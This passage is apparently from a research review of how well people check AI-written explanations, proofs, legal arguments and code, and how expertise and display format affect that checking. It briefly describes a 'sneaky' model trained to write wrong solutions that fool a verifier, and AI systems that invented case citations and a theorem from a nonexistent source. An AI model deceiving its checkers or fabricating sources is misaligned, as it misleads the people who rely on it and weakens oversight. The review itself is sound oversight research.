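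With only 16 people in each group, some of these gaps are uncertain. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it were 19 points less accurate than people with passages (about 2.2 standard errors). They were also 14 points less accurate than people with no help, but that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence that wrong explanations are worse than nothing is weaker than it looks. The study also had no answer-only display, so it can't rule out that people were following ChatGPT's verdict regardless of the reasoning that came with it.

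Judging by their comments, about 41% of the participants who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader could catch this without knowing anything about Hughes or opening a source. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would take away the clue that laypeople used most.

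A little knowledge could also mislead people. When people rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on a guess or something they thought they knew. One participant had toured Alcatraz and wrongly remembered that the prison had a music room where inmates could play as a reward.

### Showing the evidence without a verdict

If people rely too heavily on the AI's conclusion, one remedy is to show them only the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Crowdworkers judged whether sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users were accurate. Raters trained in fact-checking had already labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

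The researchers trained a model to fact-check sentences. It split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what the quotes implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. For example, it split the statement that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C into two claims, that they contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant share of what a person needs. It supported the second with a quote giving 58.8 mg per 100 grams of fruit and another giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg. Decomposed reasoning like this is especially easy to check because every part cites a source.

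The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, and it was right on 60.5% of those. About 72 crowdworkers saw each display.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

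The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. In Jain and colleagues' study, quotes alone were the only display that helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

They also tested the overall verdict by itself. When the AI was wrong, the verdict alone lowered the odds of a right answer by at most 29%, which was not a significant effect. The verdict with quotes and reasoning lowered the odds by 54%. Reasoning without a verdict did no significant harm either. The harm therefore seems to come from the combination, because the reasoning makes a wrong verdict look well supported, but the researchers report no direct test of the difference between these conditions.

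Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In a further round, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its full reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate than people who worked alone.

The case for withholding the verdict is narrower than the table suggests. Overall, the 3.5-point advantage of quotes over the fuller display was not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to easier material, the fuller display would do better whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues also found that some other displays beat quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. Hiding the verdict makes most sense for cases that are difficult for the AI, provided it can identify them.

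Quotes can be biased too, because the AI chooses them. If it left out contrary evidence, its selection could mislead people as badly as an argument could.

### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotes no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647). The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, now made people less accurate than they were alone (p = 0.004).

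This is some of the best evidence so far that the same display can help some readers and harm others, depending on their skill. The reason may simply be that practised people would have judged more of these sentences correctly on their own, so they lost more correct answers by following an AI that was wrong on four in ten of them.

But the researchers did not randomly assign people to gain experience, and those who were bad at the task may have dropped out. They compared displays within each round but did not test whether the effects changed between rounds. The skill was checking facts on the web, which a person can acquire without learning any nutrition or history.

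### When the assistant has no sources

Jain and colleagues got their best overall result by letting the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and giving people the rest, along with the quotes. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Researchers have since had trouble repeating this success on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. There was little to gain because people were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items.

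Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of AI help on 416 crowdworkers across eight sets of questions, including factual ones. With the first kind, the model offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. With the second, it split the task into subtasks, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

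The researchers took the most common answer among three people for each question. On questions the model got wrong when answering alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. Splitting the task therefore did not protect people from the model's errors any better than ordinary rationales did, though the two methods used different models.

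The subtasks were meant to direct people's attention to what the model couldn't answer. But on one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing to answer in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly approving its work.

The largest loss was on a set of factual questions called FACTS, where people were 26.3 points less accurate with candidate answers and rationales than without. The assistant could not search the web for these questions, so its rationales were not backed by sources. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Still, the gap is consistent with people accepting well-phrased answers instead of looking things up.

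### Journalists and crowdworkers with the same explanations

All these experiments tested crowdworkers. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) gave the same displays to 406 crowdworkers and an expert group of 27 journalists. Each person judged eight news items with a truthfulness rating that appeared to come from an AI. Some saw an answer-only display with just the rating. Others also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, or a short written explanation.

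The "AI" was simulated, and people wrote its explanations, partly from published fact-checks. The explanations represent what a very good system might produce. The ratings were right on six of the eight items, and the researchers chose clear-cut stories for the two wrong ratings so that participants would have a fair chance of noticing the errors.

Averaged over the displays, AI help raised crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82% and journalists' from 88% to 89%. The crowdworkers did not simply copy the AI, which would have given them 75%. With explanations in words, the gap between the groups was not significant, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that these explanations brought laypeople close to the level of experts. But by their p-values, the gap was not significant with the rating alone either (p = 0.06).

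The published test statistics allow a better comparison. With ties counted as half, they imply that a randomly chosen journalist would beat a randomly chosen crowdworker 74% of the time when both saw only the rating, 67% with highlights and 59% with an explanation. (The p-values for the first two displays do not fit these statistics and may have been swapped.) Since 50% would mean no gap, the gap seems to narrow, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. But only 8 to 10 journalists saw each display, and the fall from 74% to 59% has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be chance.

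Journalists were also much less likely than crowdworkers to agree with the two wrong ratings. But they may just have known more about the stories, which came from two well-known fact-checking sites. A journalist could have remembered the original fact-check.

The later paper *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test statistics and so appears to describe the same experiment. It adds that accuracy varied more from person to person with explanations in words, among both journalists and crowdworkers. When participants were asked how they usually judge whether news is reliable, about 69% of the answers mentioned the reputation of the source, and only 16% mentioned checking the facts. Someone who relies on reputation may be reassured by an impressive citation without opening it.

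None of these experiments gave professionals and crowdworkers the same claims split into parts, but there is clearer evidence of what professionals want from such a display. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviewees wanted explanations that trace how the model reached its conclusion, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. Above all, they wanted to be able to repeat the check themselves.

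The fact-checkers interviewed wanted more than the quotes that worked best for Jain's crowdworkers. This makes sense because fact-checkers have to publish their verdicts and defend them. A record of which searches the AI ran, and which found nothing, would also help professionals see where there is little evidence. But the interviews only show what fact-checkers ask for, and Lim and colleagues found that people do not always perform best with the reasoning format they prefer.

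Professionals also have reason to doubt the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation in which journalists found that only 58% of the sentences retrieved by an automated tool were relevant to the claim. A reader who doesn't recognize an irrelevant sentence may count it as support.

### Legal advice and legal tools

Researchers have mostly studied other questions about legal advice. Schneiders and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 laypeople in total. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. They could still tell the two apart more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured willingness to act, which differs from the ability to recognize good advice.

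In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 law students complete legal tasks, such as drafting a contract, with and without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most, though all students saved about the same amount of time.

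In a second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students work with o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model), Vincent AI (a tool that retrieves legal sources), or no AI. Both tools improved the students' work, but o1-preview also introduced some invented material. Students using Vincent AI made about as many errors of this kind as students with no AI. Connecting the model to real sources seems to have helped, although the two tools also differed in other ways.

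These studies tested advice and tools, but none showed people the same legal answer with and without the argument for it. Their participants were laypeople and students, not practising lawyers or judges. It is therefore unclear whether seeing the argument would help a client or a lawyer catch a bad answer.

### An invented precedent

Suppose a landlord keeps part of a tenant's deposit to pay for a broken door, and the tenant asks an AI system whether this is legal. The system answers that the landlord must return the whole deposit, and gives this argument:

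1. State law gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit or send a list of deductions.
2. In *Harlow v. Denby*, the state's highest court held that a landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to make any deductions.
3. This landlord sent the list after 41 days.
4. The landlord must therefore return the whole deposit.

The deadline and the dates are correct, and the conclusion follows. But *Harlow v. Denby* does not exist, and in this imaginary state a late landlord can still deduct the cost of real damage.

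The tenant can compare the date on the landlord's letter with the date she moved out, and she can probably find the deadline on a government website. Both checks succeed, which may make her trust the rest. If she searches for the case and finds nothing, she may not know what to conclude, because she has no idea whether every court decision is online. She could ask the system whether the case is real, but the answer may be yes even if the case is invented. A practising lawyer relied on such an answer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, after ChatGPT had invented several decisions. In 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000.

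A law student knows to look up every citation and has access to a database of decisions, so he could discover in a few minutes that the case is missing. He would then have to find out what the law is. His task would be harder if *Harlow v. Denby* were a real case that the system had described wrongly. He would have to read the decision, separate the ruling from the judge's passing remarks, and check whether a later court had overturned it.

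A specialist in housing law would probably object to the second step before looking anything up. She knows that landlords who miss the deadline can still deduct for damage, and she would expect to have heard of a decision to the contrary. Her knowledge would protect her less well if the state did have the strict rule and the system had invented a case to support it. She would agree with the conclusion, so she would have less reason to check the citation than the student, who looks up everything.

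The argument at least gives the tenant the name of a case to look up, which an answer alone would not have done. Splitting the argument into subquestions would isolate the question of what the court decided in *Harlow v. Denby*, but a model answering from memory could invent the decision again. Requiring the system to attach the text of each decision would help more, because all three readers would then easily see that the case was missing. Jain's system had a safeguard of this kind, which automatically checked that every quote appeared word for word in the search results. Such a check can confirm that a passage exists, but the tenant would still need someone who knows housing law to tell her whether it applies to her deposit.

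## Mathematics: checking model-written solutions at different levels of skill

A written proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, except results that others have already proved. If seeing the reasoning can make up for missing expertise in any field, mathematics is a likely one. Yet university students who have spent a year on proofs often cannot tell a valid proof from an invalid one, even when a person wrote it.

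### How students and mathematicians read proofs

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) describes a study in which 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians judged six short proofs while cameras tracked their eyes. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. The other three were debatable, so the researchers did not mark judgments of them as right or wrong.

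| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake (proof 1) | 0 | 9 |
| Clear mistake (proof 4) | 0 | 11 |
| Clear mistake (proof 6) | 0 | 8 |
| Debatable (proof 2) | 7 | 11 |
| Debatable (proof 3) | 5 | 4 |
| Debatable (proof 5) | 6 | 11 |

The students accepted the clearly flawed proofs in 52% of their judgments and the debatable ones in 48%, about as well as they would have done by guessing. Four of the proofs came from an earlier study by Selden and Selden (2003), in which eight undergraduates working without help also did no better than chance.

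Finding the mistakes did not require advanced knowledge. Proof 4 was meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Its second line states that n = 3m, which is what it should prove. Its last line concludes that m is a multiple of 3, which does not follow and is false when n is 3. Proof 6 relies on the statement that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

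The two groups took about equally long to read the proofs. The students spent 55% of their reading time looking at formulas, and the mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about the same number of minutes on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which usually express the logic. This fits Selden and Selden's suggestion that students concentrate on surface features, such as notation and calculations.

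The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly back and forth between one line and the next. Proofs often leave out the reason a line follows from earlier ones, and Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were supplying that reason themselves. On proof 6, the mathematicians made 14.9 more of these return glances at steps that needed an unstated justification than at steps that did not, compared with a difference of 5.0 for students.

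That comparison is weaker than it looks because six steps needed a justification and only two did not. If these figures are totals, people who looked back more often at every step would also show a larger difference. Eye movements also can't show what a reader was thinking, though they can show when readers are wrong about how they read. One mathematician said she normally scans a whole proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so.

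The students' results complicate the prerequisite hypothesis, that checking a step takes much the same knowledge as solving the problem. These students presumably knew that 9 is 3 × 3, but many seem to have lacked the habit of asking whether a confidently worded general statement was true. Inglis and Alcock suggest teaching that habit with short exercises in which readers explain each step to themselves. Such exercises have improved learning from texts in other subjects, but Inglis and Alcock did not test them on proofs.

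The mathematicians agreed about the clear mistakes and disagreed about everything else. Five of the 12 rejected proof 2, which Selden and Selden had labeled "The Real Thing". They split six to six on proof 5, which derives the integral of 1/x. One mathematician could not tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm it used. Another thought it was probably valid but hid too many assumptions. Some of them may have noticed problems that others missed, or they may disagree about how much a proof has to spell out. In either case, expert judgment is a more reliable standard for outright errors than for whether an argument is complete.

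### A proof that all horses are the same color

In a well-known teaching puzzle, a proof that all the horses in any group are the same color can look acceptable at every line, even though it is wrong.

1. In a group of one horse, all the horses are the same color.
2. Suppose that in every group of n horses, all the horses are the same color.
3. Take any group of n + 1 horses and line them up.
4. Leave out the last horse. By step 2, the n horses that remain are the same color.
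5. Put it back and leave out the first horse. By step 2, these n horses are also the same color.
6. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so both groups have the same color, and so do all n + 1 horses.
7. The claim is therefore true for one horse, and whenever it is true for n horses it is true for n + 1. So it is true for any number of horses.

Step 1 is true, since one horse can't differ from itself. Step 2 is a temporary assumption, which is normal in a proof by induction, where the writer proves the first case and then proves that each case leads to the next. Step 3 introduces no error, and steps 4 and 5 apply the assumption correctly. Step 6 also looks right to anyone who pictures a line of, say, five horses, because the second, third and fourth are in both groups. Step 7 is the ordinary rule of induction.

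The flaw appears only when a reader tries the argument with two horses. Leaving out either horse leaves the other by itself, so the two groups have no horse in common and nothing shows that the horses are the same color. The step from two horses to three works because the second horse belongs to both groups, and every later step works too. Only the step from one horse to two fails, but every later case depends on it.

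A reader could therefore test the argument on five horses, or ten, and become more confident in it. A mathematician would probably try the smallest case first, because arguments like this often fail there. Other readers know that horses come in different colors, so they start out looking for a mistake, an advantage they would not have with a real AI answer.

Would splitting the proof into subclaims expose the flaw? Here is one natural way to split it:

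- Is the claim true for one horse? Yes.
- If it is true for every group of n horses, are the first n of n + 1 horses the same color? Yes.
- Are the last n the same color? Yes.
- If two groups are each a single color and have a horse in common, are all the horses in them the same color? Yes.

All four answers are correct. Someone who checked them one at a time would approve the proof, because the mistake is in how the answers are combined. The last answer applies only if the two groups have a horse in common, and none of the subquestions covers whether they do. Factored decomposition, in which a model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, could produce these same correct answers and still reach a false conclusion.

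A better split would include the question "Do the two groups always have a horse in common?" A reader with no training in proofs has a fair chance of answering it, because it only involves counting. But the person or model doing the splitting would have to notice that the argument depends on the overlap. Splitting by the number of horses would also work, because the first question would be whether the claim for one horse implies the claim for two, and the flaw would be hard to miss there.

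So decomposition can let a layperson notice a hidden assumption, provided one of the pieces states it. Otherwise it may draw attention away from the gaps between lines, where the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study spent much of their effort.

### Better layouts for simple problems

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether layout affects how well people find mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of the 125 participants, undergraduates at two US universities, saw solutions to grade-school word problems in one of four formats: an ordinary chain of thought, text that appeared one step at a time, lines of simplified computer code, or a graph with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it. The last three formats, which were interactive, also summarized the problem and gave each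 quantity its own color.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of percentages is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Anyone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, above every group's average, so a format that just made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. The second column is better evidence because people can't identify the faulty step through suspicion alone. On that measure, people scored 19 points higher with the graph than with the ordinary text.

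Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which were the weakness of the subproblem format in the study by Lim and colleagues. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats, so the benefit may come from the colors or the summary rather than the graph. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic and p-value for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. Their separate comparisons support the gains in accuracy and error location but not the saving in time.

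The researchers did not analyze the results by mathematical skill, which would have been difficult because every participant had taken a mathematics course beyond high school and the problems were far below that level. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that they were studying people who check work, as a programmer reviews a colleague's code. On that reading, the study shows that people who know enough to solve a problem can still overlook a mistake in a block of text, and that a better layout probably helps them. A reader who could not have solved the problem might not benefit from the layout at all.

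Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier tried to change the reasoning itself. Their 2024 paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also used grade-school problems. They found that training a model only to reach right answers could make its solutions harder to check. They then trained a small model to judge solutions, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the judge would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong ones that it would also accept.

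As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. A small judge could therefore stand in for human readers to some extent. Training against it made good solutions easier to verify, but also produced wrong solutions that fooled people more often. These models are old and the problems very easy by current standards, so the result matters mainly as an early demonstration that developers can train for clarity to a reader separately from correctness.

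### How experts graded research-level proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. In the team's own tests for the first round, in February 2026, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

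For the second round, in June, the organizers graded solutions much as a journal reviews papers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that four AI systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 solutions. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard to review the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least two referees judged each solution, and the organizers used their reports to give it one of four verdicts.

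| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors are easy to correct, or citations are missing | 12 |
| Major revisions | The approach may work but needs significant repair | 3 |
| Reject | The approach is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, meaning one that received either of the top two verdicts. To distinguish minor from major revisions, referees partly had to judge other people's expertise. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone having to check the correction.

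The referees disagreed mostly about how serious the problems were. One called a solution essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions to its wording. The hardest case was a solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence). It relied on a "fact" that its citations did not support. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time trying to prove it, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The published summaries describe most of the rejections as unanimous.

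Refereeing the solutions was demanding even for specialists. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair one of the solutions that received major revisions. A referee described one correct solution as "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were tangled together and unmotivated. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told *Scientific American* that grading such work is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The two-day meeting compressed a process that typically takes half a year or more, according to *Scientific American*'s *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

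The referees' remarks also suggest how these proofs differ from those that mathematicians write. The AI systems tended to write out routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". One solution included proofs of things that, in the organizers' words, "no mathematician would have bothered doing". No system drew diagrams for a geometry problem where specialists expect them. The referees were not grading flawed proofs by people, so their remarks are not a controlled comparison with human errors.

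Non-experts may take careful treatment of the easy steps as a sign that the whole proof is sound, much as Palod and colleagues suspected their readers did. A specialist knows which steps are hard and can go straight to them.

On one problem, about the long-run behavior of a randomly disturbed equation, a system claimed a complete proof. It correctly identified the key point, that a certain property had to hold for every starting position. But the published result it cited for this guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions that are negligible in a precise sense. As with the horses, the argument works in nearly every case and fails because of the few that remain. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find this error subtle.

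Other failures were cruder but no easier for an outsider to catch. On a geometry problem, a system quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the person who set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. Anyone who could open the paper and read its notation would discover that it contains no such theorem. Other readers would see a short, valid deduction from a named source.

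At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement on the first or last page that they were only partial, so a layperson could have rejected those five. The organizers recruited no laypeople, so the exercise doesn't measure how many of the other errors laypeople would have missed. It also can't isolate the value of seeing the reasoning, because when the task is to prove a given statement, there is no separate answer to show without the reasoning.

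The systems had improved by October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round the best system, which combines several models, solved nine of ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. Each solved two more than the corresponding entry had in June. The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026), and some correct solutions scored poorly on the other two. A third of the best system's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten had adequate citations. Mathematicians who rely on such systems will see fewer wrong proofs but will still have to work hard to recognize the correct ones.

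### What machine-checked proofs leave to people

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The news site The Next Web counted 722. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covers 372 problems and that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%.

In June, 30 specialists spent two days refereeing 39 solutions, or about one and a half working days of expert time for each. At that rate, refereeing one solution to each of the 372 problems once would take about 570 days of expert time, and many of these manuscripts may be longer or harder than the 12-page solutions in First Proof.

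Formal verification can replace part of this checking. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The proof's length and style don't affect the result, and the writer can't fill a gap with "standard arguments" or an invented citation.

A checker of this kind would reject the horse proof at step 6. To conclude that both groups have the same color, the writer would have to supply a horse that belongs to both, for every n from 1 upward. No such horse exists when n is 1, so the checker would catch the error even if the reader was not in the habit of testing small cases.

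According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's results come with a complete Lean certificate. If that is a share of the 372 problems, people still have to check about 216 by reading the argument. OpenAI has already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for new mathematics. Only ten of the proofs come with OpenAI's prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts. For the rest, mathematicians see a finished proof and almost nothing about how the model found it, which matters little if they only want to know whether the theorem is true.

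A certificate also covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, and it is easy to produce a correct proof of the wrong statement by accident. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version defined "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualified, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Every step would be valid, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

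Most people who remember what a prime is could spot that mistake if they could read the definition. Research problems often involve objects that take several paragraphs to define, and only someone who works with those objects may notice a missing condition. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

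Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking a proof. A specialist who would need days for the full argument might compare the formal statement with the original in an hour, and several specialists could do so independently. Laypeople also gain, because they no longer have to judge a proof they can't follow. But they still have to trust someone else's reading of the definitions, and they need an expert to tell them whether the theorem is new, whether it matters, and whose ideas the proof uses.

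## Programming: repairing code that has been split into subtasks

People can test a program by running it, without following every line. If it prints a wrong answer, they know it has a fault but may not know where. Splitting the program into parts that each do one job could narrow the search. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps people repair programs, and whether it lets less skilled programmers keep up with experts.

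The problems came from programming contests, which set short puzzles and check each program against hidden tests. GPT-4 wrote the programs, and the researchers randomly picked 30 problems on which its program had failed at least one test. They paid 30 people, mostly college students, to repair the programs, which took 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts who could solve hard problems on the practice site LeetCode, and six of these had won medals in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve LeetCode's medium problems but hardly any of the hard ones.

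The study is out of date as evidence about AI. GPT-4 fully solved only 18.3% of one set of contest problems and 6.3% of the other. Newer models are also much better at finding faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in proposed code changes, counting its top five findings, for about $3 per task. The study is still useful for what it shows about people repairing programs near the limit of their skill.

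### How the researchers measured help

A model split each program into several functions (named blocks of code), each with a short description of its subtask. The researchers checked that the new version gave the same outputs as the original on the tests, so it kept the original's faults. The comparison therefore varied the program's layout and description while keeping its behavior fixed, a control that many of the medical studies lacked.

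Wen and colleagues then defined the assistive value of a split version, which rewards both better repairs and faster ones:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Here q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the total time. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start and T is 30 minutes. If a programmer takes 10 minutes to fix it completely, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the fix takes 25 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15.

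This value also depends on who does the repair, so a high value may only reflect a quick programmer. The researchers asked people to write down what had helped or hindered them, then looked for pairs of versions where the values differed substantially and the comments explained why. They found five such pairs and included them as examples in their instructions to GPT-4, which then criticized a new split, rewrote it to address the criticism, and ranked the resulting versions.

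### Two ways to split the same program

One of the training examples is a puzzle about two pirates and a row of numbered chests. On each move, a pirate picks a number x for which chests x, 2x and 2x + 1 all exist, and takes one coin from each of the three that isn't empty. The program has to find the smallest number of moves that empties every chest, or print −1 if this is impossible. It is impossible with a single chest, because there is no legal move, and with an even number of chests, because no move reaches the last one.

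If three chests hold 1, 2 and 3 coins, the only legal move takes a coin from each chest that still has one, so the answer is 3 moves. The model's program prints 1. It works backwards through pairs of chests, and for each pair it uses the smaller number of coins when it should use the larger. It then adds up the leftover coins instead of counting the moves.

The less helpful version had separate functions for preparing the list of chests and for making a move. The two impossible cases were in different functions, and so were the two faults. The more helpful version put both impossible cases into one function, `check_validity`, and left the main calculation whole. A programmer can confirm in seconds that `check_validity` is right and then turn to the calculation, which contains both faults.

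Splitting a program into more functions does not always help people more. Wen and colleagues also tried a mechanical rule that gave every loop and every condition its own function, with descriptions by GPT-4. On one set of problems, the rule produced more functions per program than the learned method (4.5 compared with 3.1), but the researchers found that it did not help people effectively. Since these versions also had descriptions, the benefit of the learned method probably didn't come from the descriptions alone.

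A good split could also reveal a mistake in the whole approach. In a puzzle about doors that affect one another, people could tell from the function names `toggle_doors` and `toggle_single_door`, before reading the details, that the program wrongly treated each door independently. Another program had separate functions for two special cases, and people quickly realized that a third was missing. By contrast, the ranked lists in the radiology experiment seem to have made it harder to think of a missing diagnosis. But the programmers already knew that their program was failing, which gave them a reason to look for what it had left out.

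### Both groups improved by the same amount

The table shows how many of the 30 programs people repaired completely. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Original program | Split program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 (30.0%) | 19 (63.3%) | +33.3 points |
| Experts | 17 (56.7%) | 27 (90.0%) | +33.3 points |
| Gap between the groups | 26.7 points | 26.7 points | none |

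Wen and colleagues emphasize that non-experts with split programs matched experts without them. The non-experts repaired 19 programs and the experts 17, which matters to anyone who can't find enough experts. However, the experts led by 26.7 points both when the two groups had split programs and when neither did.

Which group gained more from splitting the programs depends on the measure. The odds of a complete repair rose by a factor of about 4.0 for non-experts and 6.9 for experts. Splitting removed 10 of the non-experts' 21 failures and 10 of the experts' 13. Non-experts gained more speed. They reached an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40, which is 3.3 times as fast, while experts became 2.4 times as fast.

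None of these comparisons is precise enough to show which group benefited more. If the experts had repaired two fewer split programs, their odds would have risen by less than the non-experts' did. All four percentages are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each group tried to repair each version of a program once. If the attempts were independent, the difference between the two groups' gains would have a standard error of about 16 points, so the true gains could be quite different even though the observed ones are identical. The comparison of 19 repairs with 17 is also uncertain, and non-experts with help might be somewhat worse or better than unaided experts. There seems to be no direct replication.

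The evidence that decomposition helped each group is stronger (p < 0.01). There is no sign that decomposition replaced expertise. The gap between the groups did not change, which fits neither the substitution hypothesis nor the prerequisite hypothesis well.

The non-experts were competent programmers, so they may have had enough skill to use the pieces. The researchers acknowledge that beginners and people who cannot program might respond differently. Some evidence about people who cannot program is encouraging. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which splitting AI-written spreadsheet code into helper columns helped people diagnose problems.

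It is also unclear how long people kept trying. The instructions allowed them to stop after 30 minutes, but the paper reports that unaided experts spent at least 68 minutes and unaided non-experts at least 74. If people could decide when to give up, the number of complete repairs partly depends on their patience, and finding the fault faster would let more of them finish before giving up.

Splitting helped most with programs that unaided non-experts had taken more than 40 minutes to repair, and very little with those they had repaired in less than 25. There is less time to save on an easy program. But the researchers used those same unaided times to choose the hard programs, so part of the improvement may only reflect bad luck in the unaided attempts.

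### People could not tell which version would help

Wen and colleagues also asked programmers to judge which of two split versions would be easier to repair, without repairing either. Three people judged each pair, and their majority judgment agreed with the measured assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with examples from real repairs.

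Assistive value is a noisy measure because it depends on who made the repair, and this noise would pull anyone's score towards 50%. GPT-4's result shows that there was still a pattern that the programmers missed. After doing repairs, however, people rated the learned splits as more helpful than the alternatives. So they may be able to recognize a useful split once they have worked with it, but a developer who asks users to choose between layouts at a glance could easily pick the worse one.

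### From repairing programs to approving them

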